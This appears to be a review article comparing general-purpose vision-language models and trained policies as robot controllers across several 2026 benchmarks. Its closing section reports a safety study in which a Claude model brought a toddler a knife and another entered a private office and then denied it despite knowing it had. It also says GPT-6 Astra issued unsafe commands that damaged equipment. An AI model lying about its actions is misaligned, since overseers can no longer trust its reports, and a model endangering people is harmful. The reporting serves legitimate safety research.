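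The policy learned only the distinctions that the new demonstrations contained. In one set of LIBERO tasks, the added scenes varied where the destination was, but every instruction was about a bowl. When the team named a new destination, the trained policy wrongly completed the old placement in 3 of 30 runs, down from 29 of 30. But the policy still took the bowl when the team named a different object to pick up.

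## General-purpose models in control of robots

The trained policies in Spa-Bench and RoboFollow could often make the required movement but chose the wrong object. A general-purpose VLM might choose the right object but fail to make the movement, since it handles unfamiliar descriptions better but has usually had no training on the robot it controls. In the tests below, the model receives camera images and an instruction, writes a command such as moving the gripper 40 millimetres forward, then receives new images and writes the next command. It can reason before every step, look from another side and correct a mistake, so these are not single-pass results.

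### Finding the target and reaching it

*VABench* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 14 kinds of simulated task, such as grasping a bottle, putting a cube in a bowl and passing an object from one robot arm to another. Before each kind of task, the model looked at frames from a video of a successful attempt and wrote a summary of the procedure for its own use. During the task, it saw one camera image at a time. Each command could shift the gripper by 1 to 100 millimetres, turn it by 1 to 90 degrees, open or close it, or move the camera. The model received the position of its gripper but no depth measurements or object coordinates, so it had to estimate every distance from the images.

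The simulator determined whether the robot had completed the task. Each model attempted 20 scenes per task and repeated the set three times. To find out where attempts went wrong, three people reviewed one full set of 280 attempts per model and judged each attempt on nine further measures. Each score is the percentage of attempts that passed by majority vote. The reviewers agreed unanimously on 95.7% of the judgments. The table shows the three best models.

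| Measure | Qwen3.8-Max | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Located the target | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Judged the spatial relation between robot and object | 78.9 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
| Examined the details before contact | 73.9 | 77.9 | 74.6 |
| Completed the task (average of three sets) | 53.9 | 52.9 | 51.6 |

Several of the tasks involve only one object, so the perfect scores for locating the target don't show that these models could pick out a small red mug among other mugs.

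The spatial score is also a coarse measure. Four models were tested in a second set of scenes, with changes to the objects' shapes or the layout. All four averaged at least 99.3% on the measures of locating the target, looking around and judging spatial relations, but GPT-5.6 Luna completed only 18.6% of the tasks. An attempt can evidently earn a good spatial score without the precision that a grasp requires. Even in the original scenes, Qwen3.8-Max must have judged the relation correctly and still failed in at least a fifth of its attempts.

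Three of the nine measures concern mistakes, and the reviewers applied them only to attempts with a visible error. Qwen3.8-Max noticed its errors in 73.6% of these attempts but corrected them during the attempt in only 46.7%. The figures were 69.9% and 32.4% for Claude Opus 5, and 72.6% and 26.6% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. A model can detect that the gripper has closed beside the bottle but be unable to determine how far to move it.

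Success also depended on the written procedure. On three tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 73% of attempts with its own summary of the procedure and 22% with Qwen3.8-Max's. Qwen3.8-Max succeeded in 87% with that same summary, which omitted many details about the objects. Some failures in VABench may therefore come from poor instructions that a model wrote for itself rather than from misjudging the scene.

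In the longest task, the robot had to put five objects in a basket. Qwen3.8-Max placed 61 of 100 objects correctly but never all five in one attempt. If errors were independent, a 61% success rate per object would produce fewer than two complete baskets in 20 attempts on average, with about a one-in-six chance of producing none. Exact-match accuracy in counting is low for the same reason, since a single error makes the whole result wrong.

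### Choosing where to look

Zhang and Jin's team also tested whether letting the model choose its own views matters. In a second version of the tasks, four of the models could not move the camera and instead received pictures from five fixed positions at every step. The movable camera could reach all five positions, but it gave only one picture at a time, and every camera movement counted against the model's limited number of actions.

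| Model | Model moves the camera | Five fixed views |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 57.5 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.1 | 33.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54.3 | 30.4 |
| Doubao 2.1 | 15.0 | 5.4 |

All four models did much worse with the fixed views, although they had more pictures. Performance fell most in tasks that involved putting something down. Qwen3.8-Max put a cube in a bowl in 85% of attempts when it could move the camera and in 5% when it couldn't. Performance in grasping fell far less, probably because the fixed views already showed the single object clearly.

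Zhang and Jin's team does not settle the reason. The models may have had trouble combining five pictures, or the fixed views may not have shown the gap between cube and bowl from a useful angle. The movable camera could also zoom in, which spreads a small object over more visual tokens. The comparison therefore shows that controlling the camera helps, but it does not separate the benefit of a better viewpoint from that of a closer view.

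On VABench, Claude Opus 5 looked around usefully in 83.2% of its attempts, the best score of the twelve models. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* had found GPT-5.4 much worse at this, mainly because it seldom identified when it needed another view. VABench makes that need easier to identify because moving the camera is an option at every step.

### Counting objects across rooms

A model that looks around has to recognize when two views show the same object, such as a mug seen from the kitchen door and again from the hallway. *ROAM-Bench* (Ran, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 250 tasks in 27 simulated homes, offices and other interiors with up to 13 rooms. The tasks included counting objects, estimating distances, judging directions and moving an object to another place. The robot had ready-made skills for walking, opening, picking up and putting down, so the models didn't have to steer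 an arm. They had 25 actions for each room in the building.

A model can give the right count by luck. In one building, GPT-6.1 Sol correctly reported six mirrors after seeing only five. The team therefore used the simulator's records to run separate checks on each attempt:

- The answer check, *A*, tests whether the final answer or the final state of the scene is right.
- The evidence check, *N*, tests whether the model did what the task requires. For a count, it must have seen every object that belongs in the total and covered every room it was supposed to search.
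- A stricter evidence check, *S*, adds conditions such as entering every room and getting a clear view of every counted object.

Each check is worth 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if it fails. The main score, strict success, requires both a right answer and the necessary evidence:

$$T = A \times N$$

The table gives percentages for people and six of the seven models. Its fourth column shows how often the final result was wrong among attempts that passed the stricter evidence check. The last column covers the 20 tasks that ask for a number of objects. People did 100 of the 250 tasks, with one person per task.

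| | Right answer | Strict success | Wrong despite full evidence | Object counts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.0 | 84.0 | 4.1 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.2 | 69.2 | 15.9 | 50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8 | 46.8 | 31.0 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.4 | 40.0 | 34.1 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 44.0 | 31.6 | 39.8 | 30 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 28.4 | 45.7 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4 | 19.2 | 47.4 | 15 |

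Strict success has risen quickly, from 19.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 69.2% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions per task than people did, 44 compared with 54. But it counted objects correctly in only 10 of 20 tasks, and of the eleven kinds of task, it did worse only at moving an object. With just 20 counting tasks, its true success rate at counting could be between about 30% and 70%.

Some wrong counts come from missing an object or a room. But both GPT-6 models also miscounted in attempts that passed the stricter check, where every object appeared clearly in at least one picture. Ran and colleagues attribute these errors to the difficulty of recognizing the same object from different positions and combining the sightings into one total. BedBench poses the same problem on a small scale, with two pictures of each object.

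To test how much the models would benefit from better inputs, the team asked all seven to answer 139 of the questions again without exploring. These questions covered everything except moving objects.

| What the models received | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Their original exploration | 45.2 |
| The same, with every relevant picture they had taken shown again | 49.4 |
| The same, with added pictures of the relevant objects from other attempts | 58.4 |
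| Pictures from an ideal route through the rooms | 64.9 |
| The same pictures, with depth and camera positions | 77.6 |

Showing the models their own pictures again raised their scores by only four points, so forgetting was a minor problem. Showing them pictures of objects they had missed helped more. Even with a complete set of pictures, they got about a third of the questions wrong, which is the clearest evidence that they had weaknesses besides exploration.

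Adding depth and camera positions raised accuracy by another 13 points. This fits the explanation about matching objects, because two sightings at the same place in the room are probably of one object. But many of the questions ask for a distance or direction, and the added measurements help with those more directly. The results combine all question types, so they don't show how much the measurements helped with counting.

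Strict success is also an imperfect measure of spatial judgment. Of the 206 right answers that failed the evidence check, 106 came from one kind of task, in which the model had to visit two landmarks and then report the direction of its starting point. The model received its starting and final positions as numbers, so it could work out the direction without finding the landmarks. Doing so leaves the task incomplete but does not indicate poor spatial judgment. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 20 of the 30 tasks of this kind, but gave the right answer in 19 of those failures. The same tasks account for nearly half of GPT-6.1 Sol's gap between right answers and strict success.

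### Picking up the wrong object

Moving an object was the hardest task for six of the seven models in ROAM-Bench, and even GPT-6 Astra achieved strict success in only 9 of 30 attempts. It picked up a correct object in 16 attempts and carried it to the destination in 15 of those. In most of its failed attempts, therefore, it never picked up a correct object.

The other models had the same problem. In 116 of the 210 attempts across all seven models, the robot never picked up a correct object. In 102 of these, it picked up a wrong one and never corrected the mistake. Models recovered from a wrong pickup in only 15 attempts.

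This resembles the results of Spa-Bench, where robots often took the wrong one of two white cups, but the causes may differ. Only a policy trained on the task can repeat a movement it has memorized from it. The models in ROAM-Bench selected an object by marking a point in the latest picture, so a badly placed point could also make the robot pick up the wrong object. In one attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to pick up a kettle because the arm couldn't reach it, then moved closer and picked up something else.

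### General models and trained robot policies

ROAM-Bench supplied the movements, but when a model has to produce them itself, the results depend heavily on the form of its commands. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in July, compared several ways of connecting language models to simulated arms, a humanoid and a four-legged robot. The models could set the force of each joint, write a control program, train a controller or direct an existing one.

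With direct control of an arm, the models completed between 0% and 5.5% of LIBERO's kitchen tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview completed the most. Newer models generally got further before failing. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was much more likely than the older Opus 4 to reach the right object and grasp it. Mythos Preview touched and grasped objects less often than Opus 4.6 but completed more tasks because it made fewer mistakes.

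The models did far better when they supervised a VLA, approving or rejecting the movements it proposed, but the pair still usually did worse than the VLA alone. Older models rejected so many good proposals, or otherwise interfered so much, that most of the VLA's performance was lost, while pairs with the best models nearly matched the VLA alone. On tasks that the VLA couldn't do by itself, the strongest models improved the result.

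It is hard for a general model to compete with VLAs on LIBERO, because a VLA can score well there by repeating memorized movements. A benchmark with less predictable tasks is a fairer test of understanding.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months later. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tested it on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, with 50 attempts at each task. At every turn, GPT-6 Astra received three camera images and chose where the grippers should go. Ordinary planning software, with no trained policy, then calculated the joint movements. The table compares GPT-6 Astra's success rates with those of π0.5 and DM0.5, the best of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard.

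| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Generalization | 30.5 | 11.0 | 8.2 |
| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 | 4.6 |
| Long sequences | 8.3 | 19.5 | 14.7 |
| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 | 5.5 |
| Average | 22.5 | 19.3 | 6.9 |

GPT-6 Astra's overall lead is small, but it and the trained policies are good at different things. When an instruction specified how to stack blocks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 40% of attempts and the best trained policy in 2.7%. When it specified how to sort objects, the figures were 30% and 0.7%. But GPT-6 Astra built a tower in only 2% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for the best policy, and never managed to insert tubes into a rack. In one failed attempt at the tower, it knocked over the standing blocks while reaching for the next one.

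Unlike the trained policies, GPT-6 Astra received a written description of each task and of how the benchmark awards points. This was a clear advantage, but it can't be the main reason for the model's success, because GPT-5.5 received the same text and succeeded in only 0.9% of attempts.

Showing GPT-6 Astra an example of the task, by contrast, lowered its success rate. Without an example, the model succeeded in 22.9% of a set of 340 attempts. Its success rate fell to 17.9% after it saw pictures and gripper positions from a successful attempt in a different layout, and to 12.9% after it read a description of such an attempt. Zhang and Wang's team suggests that the model may have copied positions from the example that were wrong for the new scene. If so, a general model can make the same mistake as the VLAs that returned to where an object had been in training.

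### Correcting left and right by moving

A model controlling a robot can see the hand move away from the target when it reaches in the wrong direction, whereas a model answering a question about left and right gets no sign that it is wrong. Zhang and Wang's team tested whether GPT-6 Astra uses this visual feedback by altering what it saw in eight scenes where it had already picked up the right object.

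| Change | Successes out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Pictures upside down | 8 |
| Pictures mirrored left to right | 6 |
| No picture from the head camera | 6 |
| Only the picture from the right wrist | 3 |
| Every movement off by about 10 cm | 3 |

Mirroring the pictures reverses every left-right relation between objects. The model still succeeded in six of the eight scenes without being told that the pictures were mirrored. In one of them, it had to pick up a pair of scissors. Partway through, it wrote that the pictures showed the right arm beside the scissors. It then moved the left arm back and prepared the right one.

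With eight attempts per condition, the differences between rows mean little. The model also received its gripper positions as numbers after every movement, so it may have corrected its mistake using those numbers rather than the pictures. Still, the result shows that a model can misjudge left and right at first and still complete the task.

In another episode, GPT-6 Astra was holding a tube that blocked one camera's view of the rack. It moved the other arm so that its wrist camera could see the rack. The team's general instructions had recommended using an idle wrist camera this way. The model still failed every attempt at this task, which suggests that seeing the rack was not the hardest part.

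### Further tests of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra's best result comes from RoboMME, a simulated benchmark in which the robot must remember earlier events in a task. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts (92.1%), compared with 60.8% for the best trained policy on the leaderboard. A version of that policy trained on nine times as much data reached 75.5%. People scored 90.5%, though they controlled the robot differently.

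GPT-6 Astra matched or beat people on three of RoboMME's counting tasks but got half of the object counts wrong in ROAM-Bench. RoboMME tests what a robot remembers over the course of a task, while ROAM-Bench requires the robot to find objects in several rooms and recognize them again from new positions. Berman and colleagues had likewise found that models failed at walking tasks that depend on a stable memory of the surroundings.

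There is less evidence from real robots. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), GPT-6-Astra controlled a pair of real arms and followed instructions involving spatial relations. It put batteries on the plates nearest to them in both of two attempts and stacked cups on the cup marked with an X in its only attempt. The model can therefore do these tasks, but there were too few attempts to estimate how often it would succeed.

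Zhang and Wang's team stopped a larger test on real hardware after GPT-6 Astra repeatedly gave physically unreasonable or unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment, although nobody was hurt. The team had the impression that the model understood the tasks more reliably than it carried them out. A small trial reported in *VICTR* (2026) similarly found strong reasoning and planning but weak physical execution.

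One remedy is to combine a general-purpose model with a trained policy, so that each does what it does best. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra on its own with combinations in which it reviewed a trained policy's proposals or set up the scene for the policy's next movement. The combinations did better overall than GPT-6 Astra alone in several of the manipulation tests. By contrast, Berman and colleagues found that supervision by earlier models usually made the VLA perform worse.

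### A simulated humanoid

Practice also helps. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave nine models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*). The models worked as coding agents, so they could write programs to move the robot. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, from which it could keep only its own notes and code. It then made ten scored attempts in new rooms, with different lighting, layouts and task details.

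GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Success varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. All nine models succeeded in every attempt at walking to a goal without disturbing a package. These four tasks account for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes.

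The models did much worse at housework. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models got five dishes into the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

These results are good evidence of progress in control. In July, Berman and colleagues had found that no model could get the same type of humanoid to stand up from the floor when the model had to control the joints itself. The newer test is weaker evidence about how well models handle spatial descriptions, because most of its instructions name an object that can't be confused with anything else in the scene, such as the kettle or the box. A robot can succeed at these without identifying an object by its position, such as the third mug from the left.

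### Safe answers and unsafe actions

Perception errors can also make a well-behaved model dangerous. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a December study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. Each scenario had a text version, in which the model read about the situation and answered in writing, and a robot version, in which it controlled a simulated robot.

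The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text but behaved much worse in the simulation. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 entered a private office and then denied it in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had been inside.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues attribute the general decline to the models' frequent failure to understand their surroundings. This problem doesn't arise in the text version, because a written scenario can state that the object is a knife. In the simulation, the model has to recognize the knife, keep track of which object it is holding and locate the toddler.

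The number of knives delivered doesn't show which of these steps failed. Haiku 5.5 may have mistaken the knife for something harmless, or reached for another object and picked up the knife by accident, since models in ROAM-Bench often picked up the wrong object. It might also have recognized the knife but not considered the danger while steering the robot. Only the first two would be errors of perception or control. Giving the model a correct written list of the objects around it, including the one in its hand, would help distinguish these explanations.

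Misperception can't fully explain why models denied entering the private office. The 62 runs include only denials by a model that knew or suspected the robot had gone in, not honest mistakes by a model that had lost its way. Poor perception may still have contributed by leading the robot into the office or leaving the model unsure where it had been.

The team designed the scenarios to bring out failures and warns that the rates don't reflect how often failures would occur in the real world. The results don't mean, for example, that a household robot would bring a child a knife in three out of ten errands. The same warning applies to the text versions, which presented the same six situations, but the models had almost no trouble with them.
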